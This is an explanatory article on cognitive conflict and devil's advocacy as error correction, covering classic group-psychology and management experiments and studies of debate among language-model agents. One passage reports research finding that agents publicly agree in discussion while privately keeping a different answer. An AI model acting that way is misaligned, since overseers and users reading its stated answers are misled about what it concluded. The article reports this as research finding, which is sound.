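# Cognitive conflict and devil's advocacy as error correction in human groups and in groups of language models

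## What cognitive conflict and devil's advocacy are

Cognitive conflict is disagreement among group members about the task itself, whether over the facts, how to interpret them, or which option is best. Devil's advocacy is a procedure for producing such disagreement on purpose. The group appoints one member to criticise the option it favours, whatever that member believes. Psychologists and management researchers have studied both since the 1960s as ways for a group to find its own mistakes. More recently, engineers have tried them on groups of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots.

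### A committee that agreed at once

Three students in a Munich laboratory acted as an airline's selection committee, choosing a long-haul pilot from four candidates. They told each other whom they preferred and found that all three favored the same candidate, who was the wrong choice. They selected that candidate without mentioning any facts about any of the four.

The committee was one of 135 in an experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), reported in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. On the full file, Candidate C was clearly best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good points and six bad ones. Of 71 other students who saw the full file, 62 chose C. But each committee member received a sheet with only six of the ten facts about each candidate. Every sheet listed all four of A's good points and two of A's bad ones,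 a different two for each member. Every sheet also listed all three of C's bad points but only three good ones, because most of C's good points were split among the three sheets. The facts were distributed so that A looked better than C to every member. Of 83 students who worked alone from one such sheet, nine chose C.

In a *hidden profile* task like this one, members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. The instructions told the students that each of them held some unique facts and that one candidate was clearly the best. Although they knew this and had each read the sheet correctly, they saw no reason to keep talking once they had agreed on a favourite.

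Their mistakes were also *correlated errors*, meaning that members tend to be wrong on the same questions. All three votes for A rest on much the same misleading selection of facts, so the second and third add very little to the first, and the unanimous result is weaker support for A than it looks. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) similarly cites research on team decisions that treats advisers as redundant when their recommendations correlate highly.

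### Kinds of disagreement

Cognitive conflict differs from *relationship conflict*, which is personal friction between members and which some authors call affective conflict. For example, one of the bad points in the pilot files was that a candidate "is said to be a know-it-all". A member who raises this against the favoured candidate starts a cognitive conflict, while a member who says it about another member of the group starts a relationship conflict. In *The effects of top management team size and interaction norms*, Amason and Sapienza trace cognitive conflict to differences in perspective and affective conflict to personal disaffection.

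Researchers who study working teams usually distinguish cognitive conflict from personal conflict by questionnaire, asking how often people in the group disagree about the work and, separately, how much friction, anger or clash of personalities there is. But in the studies that De Dreu and Weingart pooled, teams that reported more of one kind also tended to report more of the other, with an average correlation of 0.54.

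Objections can also differ in where they come from, even when they use exactly the same words. If the third student had read the sheet and preferred D, an objection to A would be *genuine dissent*, which comes from a member's own prior judgement. If all three students preferred A and somebody told the third to argue against it anyway, the objection would be *assigned dissent*, which exists because a role demands it. Some studies call this contrived dissent.

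The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks it matters a great deal whether the critic means it. She told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a critic's real disagreement is what makes listeners rethink, and that people wrongly assume the same information must have the same effect when the critic is only playing a role. You cannot properly argue with a person who is pretending. However, a group cannot produce genuine dissent on demand. The committee that chose A had no genuine dissenter, though it could have appointed a critic within seconds.

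The University of Udine's guide *Dialectical Approach* describes how devil's advocacy works. Someone advocates a plan, here "hire A", and an appointed critic checks it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies. The critic then either writes a report or confronts the plan's advocate in front of the decision-makers. The critic doesn't have to believe the objections or name a better candidate.

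In *dialectical inquiry*, someone must argue against the first plan by presenting a full counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. The case for A assumes that the facts all three members share give a fair picture of the candidates. If the telling facts are instead the ones only one member holds, there may be a case for C. The management researcher Richard Cosier regarded this duty to specify an alternative as the fundamental difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, and suspected that groups could get the benefits without it.

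Both procedures can fail in the pilot case. A good devil's advocate would draw out all six of A's bad points, but B and D would still look as attractive as A did at the start, and the committee might choose one of them instead. A counter-plan would at least make the committee consider a second candidate, but that candidate could be B.

### Where the idea came from

"Devil's advocate" was the popular title of the Promoter of the Faith, a Catholic church official who had to prepare in writing all possible arguments against declaring a person a saint, including some that seemed slight (Burtsell, 1907, *Advocatus Diaboli*). The sources disagree about when the office began. Burtsell places it in a Vatican department that Pope Sixtus V established in 1587, but finds the first formal mention of such an officer earlier, under Leo X (1513–21). Fanning (1911), in *Promotor Fidei*, says Clement XI created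 it on 7 April 1708. In *Devil's Advocate*, Molinari says the function existed before 1708 but was combined with the post of fiscal advocate until Clement separated the two, which probably reconciles these accounts. John Paul II ended the adversarial role in 1983. The post had required the promoter to raise objections whatever he privately thought of the candidate, a practice now called assigned dissent.

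In *Groupthink*, an article from the early 1970s, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis recommended the same device to governments. He wanted to know how President Kennedy's able advisers had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed landing in Cuba in 1961. He attributed the decision to *groupthink*. In a close-knit group, the wish for agreement can become strong enough to override a realistic appraisal of the alternatives. Members come to believe, wrongly, that they all agree, partly because they take silence for consent.

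One of the silent men, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, set out strong objections to the invasion in a memorandum to the President but kept them to himself in the meetings. This comes close to what researchers now call *withholding*, which means stating the majority's answer in public while giving a different one in private. It is not quite groupthink in Janis's sense, because groupthink is not deliberate and Schlesinger knew what he was keeping back. But the other advisers could not have told whether his silence was deliberate.

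Janis listed nine remedies. One was for the leader to make every member a critical evaluator and to accept criticism of his own judgement, to bring out doubts that people already have. Another was to have at least one member play devil's advocate whenever the group weighs alternatives, challenging the majority's case as "a good lawyer" would. Janis therefore recommended both inviting genuine dissent and assigning dissent, without comparing them. He based his advice on histories of two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, rather than on tests of each remedy. He also conceded that open criticism could prolong debates and leave people feeling rejected or angry. In other words, cognitive conflict could turn into relationship conflict.

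Business planning had its own version by then, dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason proposed in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). Mason argued that a good planning technique should expose the assumptions planners make without noticing, so that managers can reconsider them, and should also suggest better ones. He thought existing techniques often failed on these counts, and he tried out dialectical inquiry at a company, RMK Abrasives. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019), Fjermestad counted 52 studies of such procedures in the fifty years that followed.

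### Groups of language models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text and produces text in reply to its input. In research on groups of models, an *agent* is often just one running copy of a model, with a question to answer and perhaps a role to play. Because the model picks its words partly at random, five copies can give five different answers to the same question. An *ensemble* is a group of agents whose answers a system combines. The agents may be copies of one model or different models.

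Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, define the two main ways of combining them in a single notation. Each of $N$ agents first answers the question $x$ alone; call agent $i$'s answer $y_{i,0}$. A *majority vote* takes the most common of these independent answers, with no discussion:

$$y_0 = V(y_{1,0}, \dots, y_{N,0}).$$

In *multi-agent debate* the agents go on to read each other's answers and revise over one or more rounds. At round $t$, agent $i$ receives the question again together with $R_i^{(t)}$, the set of answers that it and the agents it can observe gave in the previous round, and produces a new answer:

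$$y_{i,t} = D(x; R_i^{(t)}).$$

After $T$ rounds, the system counts the latest answers with the same function $V$. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also ends its debates with a majority vote. A vote without discussion is therefore a debate of this type with $T = 0$.

Voting helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. If five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. If all five go wrong on the same questions, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent. Copies of one model may well make the same mistakes. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) therefore distinguishes repeated sampling of one model, where the samples never see each other, from debates between instances and from ensembles of different models.

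Builders of debate systems hoped, as Choi and colleagues put it, that interaction would improve models' reasoning as deliberation improves people's. But agents that agree from the start have little to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) recounts two early findings on this problem. Du and colleagues found that debate helps most when the first answers are diverse and wrong in different ways, and Liang and colleagues found that models quickly "lock in" to one solution unless something encourages them to diverge. Both findings pointed towards a devil's advocate, since telling an agent to disagree is a simple way to encourage divergence.

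Other builders want to put the artificial critic into a group of people. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) proposes AI agents as devil's advocates because people appointed to the role can struggle to argue what they do not believe, which makes their objections weak. Wang and Kuang (2026) add in *Beyond One User and One Model* that challenging a colleague is risky, especially in a hierarchy, and that no team member has to take that risk if the software routinely raises the objection. Both arguments are about producing objections, and neither addresses Nemeth's complaint about how listeners treat an objection that they know nobody holds.

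Researchers can avoid the question of what a language model believes by looking at what it answered earlier. Genuine dissent then means disagreement that comes from the answer the model gave before seeing the others' answers, without any instruction to oppose them. If a prompt told the model to object, the dissent is assigned. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of agents that give in to a majority, also avoids claims about belief. It looks for traces of the original premise in the model's internal activity and uses "dissent" to mean only that the premise is still there.

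Models can also withhold disagreement, at least in the behavioural sense. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) recorded each agent's public stance and private answer in every round to compare them. It reports that most earlier studies that separated the two found agents agreeing in the discussion while privately keeping, or later returning to, a different answer. When this happens, a count of public answers overstates how much the group agrees, much as it would have in Kennedy's cabinet room.

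### Three things that "better" can mean

When researchers report that disagreement helped a group, they may have measured any of three outcomes, and readers often take one for another.

Some researchers count *thoughts or information*. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment by Nemeth in which each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that appeared to come from other participants. One of these supposed participants agreed with the rest, dissented sincerely, or dissented in the role of devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both kinds of dissent. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and coders counted them, separating participants' own ideas from paraphrases of others' arguments. This is a sensible way to find out whether dissent makes people think, but a longer list of thoughts does not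 necessarily lead to a better award.

Other researchers measure *bias in the search for information*, the tendency of a group that already has a favourite to look mainly for material that supports it. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues studied 201 employees and managers to compare genuine dissent with devil's advocacy as ways to reduce this bias.

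The remaining outcome is *accuracy*, whether the final answer is right. For the pilot committee this means C or not C.

One of the three can easily improve without the others. If the committee had talked for another half hour, mostly about A's four good points, which everybody had on the sheet, it would have exchanged more information with the same bias. If it had asked even-handedly for everything good and bad about A, discovered that A was a poor choice, and hired B, its search would have been much less biased but its decision just as wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues criticize much of the earlier research on dissent because studies of the discussion alone cannot establish that the decision improved. They are also wary of studies that ask members afterwards how much they disagreed and how well things went, because people who believe that debate makes for good decisions may remember it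 that way.

Accuracy is easier to measure with language models, since researchers mostly test them on questions with known answers, but whether debate appears to help depends on what it is compared with. Choi and colleagues gave seven sets of test questions to copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. Five agents that read one another's answers for two rounds averaged 73.8 per cent. A single agent averaged 72.1 per cent, and a majority vote among five agents without debate averaged 76.9 per cent.

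## Theories of how disagreement corrects errors

An objection can improve a group's answer only by changing what someone in the group says or thinks. Psychologists have described at least five ways this might happen, and they require different things of the critic. A critic needs good reasons to win an argument, but can show that disagreeing is possible even if insincere and mistaken.

### An ally against the majority

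The oldest account starts with people who know the right answer but don't give it. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) described groups of seven to nine male students who took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. All but one student in each group were accomplices of the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials the accomplices gave the same wrong answer. People matching such lines alone err less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 real subjects went along with the wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of their choices, although about a quarter of them never did. *The power of social influence* cites a somewhat lower average error rate of 25 per cent across 44 strict replications.

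The size of the majority mattered only up to a point. A single opponent produced errors 3.6 per cent of the time, two opponents 13.6 per cent and three 31.8 per cent, but fifteen opponents produced no more errors than three. Unanimity mattered far more. When Asch gave the subject one truthful partner, errors fell to about a quarter of their former rate. The University of Kentucky's *Conformity and Deviance* reports that the error rate fell from 32 per cent to 10.4 per cent when the partner was a second real subject, and to 5.5 per cent when the partner was an accomplice told to answer correctly throughout. The accomplice helped more, presumably because a real subject could also give in.

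To test whether the partner had helped simply by being right, Asch told an accomplice to disagree with both the majority and the subject. When this dissenter chose a line that was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's, the majority's effect fell by about a third. When the dissenter chose a line even worse than the majority's, the subjects' errors dropped to 9 per cent, almost as low as with a partner who was right, and all the remaining errors were moderate.

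According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, Vernon Allen and John Levine found in 1969 that a dissenter reduced conformity even when giving a wrong answer, and in 1971 that an ally in thick glasses, whose eyesight the subject had reason to doubt, did so too. An ally with good eyesight reduced conformity more. On questions of opinion, which have no correct answer, Allen and Levine found that a dissenter reduced conformity only by taking the subject's side.

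A group member who sees the right answer but hears everyone else give another one either doubts his own answer or fears standing out. When somebody breaks the unanimity, he learns that disagreement is possible and says what he sees. Asch's interviews suggest that both doubt and fear were at work. Apart from a few who said they had really seen the wrong line as equal, about half of those who conformed had concluded that they must be mistaken, according to the University of Kentucky chapter. The rest thought they were right but went along anyway, so only they were withholding their judgment in the strict sense.

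But resisting the majority with a partner did not teach subjects to resist it alone. In one variation, the partner answered correctly for six trials, during which 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent, and then joined the majority. The subjects' errors immediately rose to nearly the level of people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean.

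*Rethinking conformity and imitation* notes that most answers in Asch's experiments did not conform. People contradicted a unanimous majority two thirds of the time and a large but incomplete one 95 per cent of the time. The difference fits the idea that dissent works by freeing people to say what they privately think. This idea predicts that a dissenter will bring public answers closer to private ones whatever the dissenter says, but will do little for a group in which nobody has the right answer to begin with. All three members of the Munich pilot committee privately preferred the wrong candidate, so an ally would not have freed anyone to vote for the right one.

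### What a minority does to private thinking

The French social psychologist Serge Moscovici thought a dissenter could do more than release opinions people already had. He reversed Asch's arrangement, putting two accomplices among four real subjects and having the accomplices call blue slides green. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reports that when the accomplices said "green" every time, the real subjects said it in 8.42 per cent of their answers, against 0.25 per cent in a control group. When the accomplices said it only two thirds of the time, the figure was 1.25 per cent, not significantly different from the control group's.

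A later version of the experiment added a majority of four accomplices facing two real subjects. Subjects facing this consistent majority answered "green" 40.16 per cent of the time, about four times as often as those facing the consistent minority. Afterwards, the subjects judged alone where a graded series of colours turned from blue to green. But only those who had faced the consistent minority drew the line in a different place from the control group. The minority had apparently changed how subjects saw the colours, whereas the majority had changed the answers they gave in the group.

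Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, explain the difference by what people attend to. A person who disagrees with a majority asks why the others see something different, and compares answers without looking again at the slide. When a minority disagrees, the person first assumes that the minority is wrong. If the minority persists and seems confident, the person checks its answer against the object to see whether it might be partly true, a process Moscovici called *validation*. Agreeing aloud would mean joining the deviants, so any change, which Moscovici called *conversion*, appears later and in private.

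Under this theory, dissent therefore has influence only when the dissenter looks committed and listeners cannot easily explain the dissent away. Butera and colleagues describe a line-judging experiment in which a minority had a private influence under ordinary instructions, but not when the experimenter said that the task involved optical illusions. People could then attribute the odd answer to a mistake and had no reason to check it.

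Moscovici and Personnaz used afterimages to test whether another person's judgement can change what people see. A white screen looks yellow-orange to someone who has just stared at blue, and red-purple to someone who has just stared at green. The researchers showed 46 women a blue slide while an accomplice called it green. They told some of the women that most people agreed with the accomplice, and others that few did. Afterimages shifted towards red-purple only among the women who thought the accomplice's view was rare, and the shift was clearest after the accomplice had left the room.

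The afterimage evidence has not held up well. One of the replications that Butera and colleagues review found the shift with both majorities and minorities, and another found it only among participants who suspected a trick. Robin Martin then pointed out that the original slide let through a good deal of green light, so anyone who looked harder would see more green in it. With a purely blue slide, the afterimages moved the other way. A bizarre answer probably made people look more carefully, whoever gave it. This explanation weakens Moscovici's contrast between majorities and minorities, but looking more carefully can still help a group that is about to make a mistake. A 1994 meta-analysis found that minorities have more influence in private than in public, as Moscovici's theory predicts, but that majorities change private views too, which goes against it.

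Moscovici's account also implies that disagreement can introduce errors. It predicts that people will move, privately and with a delay, towards the minority's position, even when the minority is wrong.

Charlan Nemeth argued in 1986 that people who find a majority against them feel stress, because they think the majority is probably right and may disapprove of them. The stress narrows their attention to the majority's answer. People who face a dissenting minority feel less stress, because they expect the minority to be wrong and it can do little to punish them. They look at the problem from more sides, which Nemeth called *divergent thinking*, and may find a correct answer that nobody had proposed. Martin, in *Minority influence and argument generation*, explains that a minority should make people produce more arguments for and against its position on Moscovici's theory, but a wider and more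 original range of arguments on Nemeth's.

Nemeth and Joel Wachtler tested this in 1983 by asking groups of six which of six drawings contained a given figure. Three drawings did, but the figure was obvious in only one. Each group included either a majority of four accomplices or a minority of two, who named the obvious drawing and a difficult one that did not always contain the figure. Participants copied the majority more than the minority. Those who heard the minority, however, found more drawings that no accomplice had named. Only their correct choices increased, so they weren't just guessing more freely. It made no difference whether the minority was right.

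Other tasks gave similar results. Nemeth and colleagues found that people who had heard a minority call blue things green later gave more word associations to "blue" and "green", and less common ones, than people who had heard a majority do so. Nemeth and Kwan (1987) used anagrams in *Minority Influence, Divergent Thinking and Detection of Correct Solutions*. Participants exposed to a minority's strategy for finding words used every available strategy and found more correct words, while those exposed to a majority's strategy overused it and did about as well as people exposed to neither.

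Martin and Hewstone, in *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, gave people a problem with one of three solutions, then a second problem with the same structure, and got a result that contradicts Nemeth's theory. Butera and colleagues describe four experiments by Diane Mackie in which majorities, rather than minorities, made people think harder about the arguments. Divergent thinking also doesn't suit every task. Peterson and Nemeth (1996), in *Focus versus flexibility*, found that majority influence could help when people had to concentrate on a single dimension of a problem.

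Unlike a count of thoughts, the drawing and anagram tasks measure accuracy, but they measure what one person finds after hearing a dissenter. A group also has to recognise the new answer as correct and adopt it, and Nemeth's theory explains much less about that step.

### Two wrong answers that lead to a right one

In the 1970s Willem Doise, Gabriel Mugny and Anne-Nelly Perret-Clermont, working in Geneva, studied how children come to understand quantities. When young children see two equal rods side by side and one is then pushed forward, they often say that this rod is now longer because it sticks out. In one experiment, an adult responded with the equally wrong claim that the other rod was longer because it stuck out at the other end. Children who were contradicted in this way still made more progress on later tests than children who were not contradicted.

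Doise and Mugny called this process *socio-cognitive conflict*. The child attends to one end of the rods, and the adult's answer draws attention to the other end. The two answers cannot both be true, and the adult expects the two of them to settle the disagreement. The child can resolve it by finding a rule that covers both observations, which is that whatever a rod gains at one end it loses at the other. A child working alone could notice both ends, but nothing would force the child to reconcile the two observations.

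A weakness of this theory is that a child can also end a disagreement with an adult by giving in, which teaches the child nothing about rods. Later work in this tradition therefore distinguishes *epistemic* regulation of a conflict, in which people work out how both answers could have arisen, from *relational* regulation, in which they settle who is more competent or important. People regulate a conflict relationally when they defer to someone of higher status, and also when they refuse to yield to protect their own status.

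If this is right, the same disagreement should help people who are cooperating and harm people who are competing. Toma, Gilles and Butera tested this on adults in *Strategic use of preference confirmation in group decision making*, using a hidden profile task. Eighty French students imagined they were police inspectors looking for the person responsible for a car accident. The clues they were first given pointed to a Mr X, but the full set pointed to his son. Each student then read more clues from two fictitious colleagues. Some students were told that these colleagues suspected other people, while others weren't told whom they suspected. The students also read either that success would get all three inspectors promoted or that only one could be promoted.

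Competition made students more stubborn only when someone disagreed with them. Among students who faced disagreement, 14 of 20 stuck to Mr X under competition and 4 of 20 under cooperation. Without disagreement, the numbers were 7 and 6.

The counts of correct answers, which Toma and colleagues report in a footnote, are less favorable to dissent. In this first study, 24 of 40 students found the culprit when they knew nothing of their colleagues' preferences, but only 13 of 40 did when they knew that the colleagues disagreed. In a second study, among students who faced disagreement, 9 of 20 answered correctly under cooperation, 2 of 20 under competition, and 3 of 20 when they had no particular goal. The students were reading a script and could not work through the disagreement with a partner, but the results still fit the theory's claim that contradiction alone isn't enough.

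### Same facts, different weights

Kenneth Hammond, an American psychologist, observed that people often disagree even when they have the same information and goal. He thought this was because they weigh the evidence differently. Two managers hiring a pilot may both know a candidate's test scores and reputation for staying calm, but one may rely mainly on the scores and the other on the reputation. Hammond called this cognitive conflict and thought it could persist without anyone being selfish or unreasonable.

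From the 1960s, Hammond and the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer produced such conflicts in the laboratory. They trained two people separately on a prediction task so that each learned to rely on a different cue. Then they brought the pair together on a task in which both cues mattered, asked for individual and joint judgements, and gave the correct answer after each trial.

The method allows researchers to split disagreement into parts. Suppose that two people judge many cases, and that a weighted sum of the cues is fitted to each person's judgements. The correlation between their judgements is then

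$$r_{12} = G\,R_1R_2 + C\sqrt{1-R_1^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_2^2}.$$

Here $G$ is the correlation between the two people's weighted sums, so it measures how similar their policies are. $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how closely each person's judgements follow their own weighted sum, and $C$ is the correlation between the parts of their judgements that the sums don't explain. If those parts are unrelated, $C$ is zero. In that case, if two people have identical policies ($G = 1$) and each applies them with a consistency of 0.8, their judgements will correlate at only 0.64. They will still disagree about particular cases even though they no longer differ in principle.

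Brehmer found that people's policies for weighting the cues became more alike over the joint trials, but their agreement improved much less. They gave up their old weights faster than they learned to use new ones, so their judgements became erratic. Each person saw a partner who kept disagreeing for no visible reason, which can easily turn a disagreement about cues into dislike of the partner.

On this account, disagreement corrects an error by showing that the evidence can be weighted differently, and each side can be partly right. Discussion does this poorly because people describe their own weights badly. The account therefore predicts that a group will gain more from seeing each member's weights than from arguing over conclusions.

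Richard Cosier and Gerald Rose brought these ideas into management research in *Cognitive Conflict and Goal Conflict Effects on Task Performance* (1977). They distinguished disagreement over how to read the cues from conflict between people who want different outcomes. The distinction helps in judging a devil's advocate, who is supposed to create the first kind of conflict without the second. But it doesn't cover every error. The members of the pilot committee lacked facts that they could not have obtained by reweighting the ones on their sheets.

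### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, rather than for helping individuals think alone. People produce arguments to persuade others and evaluate arguments to avoid being fooled. On this view, people are biased when they produce arguments because they are acting as advocates, who look for points on one side. They are more demanding when they evaluate other people's arguments.

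People reasoning alone tend to collect arguments for their first guess. When members of a group disagree, each side collects arguments for its own view and checks the other side's, so the work of finding arguments is divided. If the members can recognise a good argument, the group adopts the better answer even when only one person supported it at first.

The standard illustration is a puzzle Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Most people choose E, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9 per cent of students working alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent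 of groups of five or six.

A group of that size would often contain at most one person who could solve the puzzle alone. A majority vote in such a group would nearly always be wrong, so the groups must have gained something from talking. In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested whether members simply followed whoever seemed most confident, and concluded that arguments explained the groups' success better than confidence did.

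The selection task is close to the best case for discussion, because anyone who hears the argument about the 7 can check it in a few seconds. Few business decisions can be checked so easily. The theory predicts large gains from discussion when a correct answer can be demonstrated, and much smaller gains when it can't. It also predicts that discussion will do little good in a group that agrees from the start, since its members will all produce arguments for the same side, if they produce any.

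### What each account asks of the dissenter

| Account | Must the dissenter be sincere? | Must the dissenter be right? | What else has to happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking unanimity | No | No | Another member must already have the right answer |
| Moscovici's validation | Must appear committed | Yes, if the change is to be an improvement | Listeners must check the claim and not dismiss it |
| Nemeth's divergent thinking | Yes, according to Nemeth | No | The group must recognise any better answer that turns up |
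| Socio-cognitive conflict | No | No | Both sides must settle the matter by reasoning |
| Different weights | No | No, only informative | Members must see and steadily apply the new weights |
| Argumentative theory | No, though belief may help in finding arguments | Somebody must have a good argument for the right answer | Listeners must be able to judge it |

The theory that dissent works by breaking unanimity comes closest to requiring only that someone hear an objection, and under it a bare "I disagree" would work as well as a reason. Under the argumentative theory, an insincere critic can also succeed if the objection is good. Devil's advocacy has the best chance of working under these two theories.

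The dissenters in the experiments of Asch, Moscovici and Nemeth were mostly actors following the experimenter's instructions. They influenced the listeners, who thought they were sincere. The experiments therefore don't show that critics must believe their own criticism. They also leave open whether dissent still has this effect when everyone knows the critic is playing a part, as is usual with a devil's advocate.

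Nemeth told Schlitz that devil's advocacy mostly doesn't work the way authentic dissent does. But she made an exception for an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff spend several days writing out why a purchase they have already decided on is wrong, and then have to defend the document under questioning. She called this "a clone of authentic dissent". The staff begin by believing the opposite of what they write, and Nemeth hopes the exercise will stimulate thinking in the writers themselves.

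## Experiments that appoint a critic

Management researchers have mostly studied objections that people were assigned to raise, with everyone aware of the assignment. But their research began at a company where people really disagreed.

### From a divided company to the laboratory

*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes how Richard Mason tried out dialectical inquiry in the 1960s at a company whose top executives were split into two groups with opposite views of how the business worked. The executives had to decide before they could test the assumptions behind either view, so Mason presented both cases to them and focused on those assumptions. He showed that ordinary figures such as profit and return on investment could each support either plan. Until then the executives had thought they were arguing about the figures.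 After watching the debate, they drew up a new plan.

*A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* presents the case as evidence that the method exposes assumptions, and the case is decent evidence of that. The case can't show that the new plan was better than the one the executives would have reached without Mason, because nobody knows what that plan would have been. The two camps also existed before Mason arrived, so he was organising genuine dissent, and a critic who has to make up objections may not do as well.

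Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978) made the missing comparison in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*. In one of their experiments, which Simko describes, 108 business undergraduates managed a small simulated shop that sold two products. They set prices, product mix, advertising and sales promotion over eight rounds. They did not know that they were working in three different markets. After the second round, one group received an expert's plan, a second received the plan with a critique of it (devil's advocacy), and a third received the plan with a counter-plan (dialectical inquiry). A control group received no advice.

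In all three markets, students with the critique made more profit than students with the counter-plan or the expert's plan alone. They also made more than the control group in two of the three. The result favoured devil's advocacy, and it was measured in profit rather than opinions of the discussion. But the devil's advocate was only a text, so the students had nobody to argue with. Simko objects that the experiment left out the structured debate central to Mason's method.

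In 1980 Cosier and Aplin made a similar comparison by post, with planners from the charity United Way of America. Each planner, again working alone, read a case and a committee's report and then wrote a plan. Judges gave the most consistently low ratings to planners who had received a plan and a counter-plan, and thought these planners took too few risks.

### The dispute over prediction tasks

Several of the early experiments used an even simpler task, which grew out of Hammond's and Brehmer's work on cues. A participant has to predict a company's price/earnings ratio, which is its share price divided by its yearly profit per share. The participant sees three cues: how easily the company can pay its short-term debts, how fast it sells its stock, and how much it has borrowed. In a typical task of this kind, the experimenter generates the right answer from a formula such as

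$$y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3 + e,$$

where the $x$'s are the cues, the $b$'s are their true weights and $e$ is random variation. The experimenter also decides what share of the variation in $y$ the cues explain, written $R^2$. If $R^2$ is 0.5, even somebody who knew the weights exactly would make predictions that correlate only 0.71 with the right answers, because 0.71 is the square root of 0.5. The task is therefore uncertain, as business is, but the experimenter can score every prediction.

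In the other 1978 experiment by Cosier, Ruble and Aplin, 84 MBA students made predictions after receiving advice that either conflicted or roughly agreed. The students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it did not make their predictions significantly more accurate, so their opinions were a misleading measure of whether conflict worked.

Cosier then compared an expert's advice, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on tasks of this type. Chanin and Shapiro (1982) report in *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies* that dialectical inquiry did worse than the other two in these experiments or, at best, equally well. In a 1980 experiment with three decision contexts and three levels of goal difficulty, Cosier found no overall difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy.

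Cosier and Charles Schwenk, who tested 96 undergraduates in 1980, suggested why the counter-plan had done poorly. If one expert says that debt matters most, another says that sales of stock matter most, and both are wrong, a person who receives both plans may simply pick one. Someone who hears only that the first expert has overrated debt has no second plan to pick and is more likely to go back to the data. Two years later Schwenk added a condition in which participants received the plan, a critique and a counter-plan. Both these participants and those who received the critique without a counter-plan did better than participants who received the plan and a counter-plan.

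Chanin and Shapiro replied that Schwenk had reinvented dialectical inquiry. In Mason's version the two sides criticise each other's plans, so a proper test should have included criticism from the start. This is a fair point. It means the early results suggest that a critique helps more than a second proposal does, but provide much less evidence about how devil's advocacy compares with a real debate between two plans.

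Mason's collaborator Ian Mitroff went further, regarding dialectical inquiry as a way for people with a stake in a problem to learn about it and invent new options, rather than choose from a list. He and Mason also argued that planning largely could not be studied with ordinary experiments. Cosier replied in *Further Thoughts on Dialectical Inquiry* (1981), insisting that planning needed controlled experiments and objecting to the rejection of unfavourable evidence. Cosier seems right. A prediction task resembles a board meeting only loosely, but if no experiment could count against dialectical inquiry, managers could not find out whether it is worth their time.

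A more technical criticism was more serious for the prediction experiments. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that results depended on the order in which participants read the material. If people tend to stick with the first plan they read, dialectical inquiry will look good when the better plan comes first and bad when it comes second, although the procedure is the same. An experimenter who uses only one order can't separate the effect of conflict from the effect of order. Cosier's 1980 experiment had a related problem, since the order of its three decision contexts also mattered.

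### Three procedures on one business case

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan dropped the prediction task and had groups of MBA students discuss a business case. They compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with *consensus*, in which a group talks until its members agree.

An example from Simko shows how the procedures differ. A company keeps losing market share. Its managers could restructure to cut costs, but that would be the wrong remedy if the real problem is an unhappy sales force. Suppose four people have to advise this company.

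Under consensus, all four discuss the case until they have recommendations that everyone can accept. If the first speaker proposes restructuring and the others think it sounds sensible, the group may never ask why customers are leaving.

Under devil's advocacy, the four split into two pairs. The first pair writes down its recommendation to restructure and the assumptions behind it: customers leave because rivals are cheaper, and restructuring would cut costs enough to match them. The second pair looks for everything that is wrong with this. It might point out that many customers have gone to more expensive rivals. The first pair revises its plan and the second pair criticises it again, until both pairs accept the assumptions and the group settles its recommendations.

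Under dialectical inquiry, the second pair has to reverse the first pair's assumptions and build a plan on the reversed ones. It assumes that customers leave because demoralised salespeople neglect them, and recommends better pay and training. The pairs present their plans and debate them. Then all four people agree on which assumptions have survived the debate and write recommendations that fit those. The recommendations may combine parts of both plans or be something new.

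Judges who taught or researched management rated each group's recommendations and assumptions. Simko reports that both conflict procedures produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and that dialectical inquiry brought out assumptions better than devil's advocacy did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working with their group, and more accepting of its decision.

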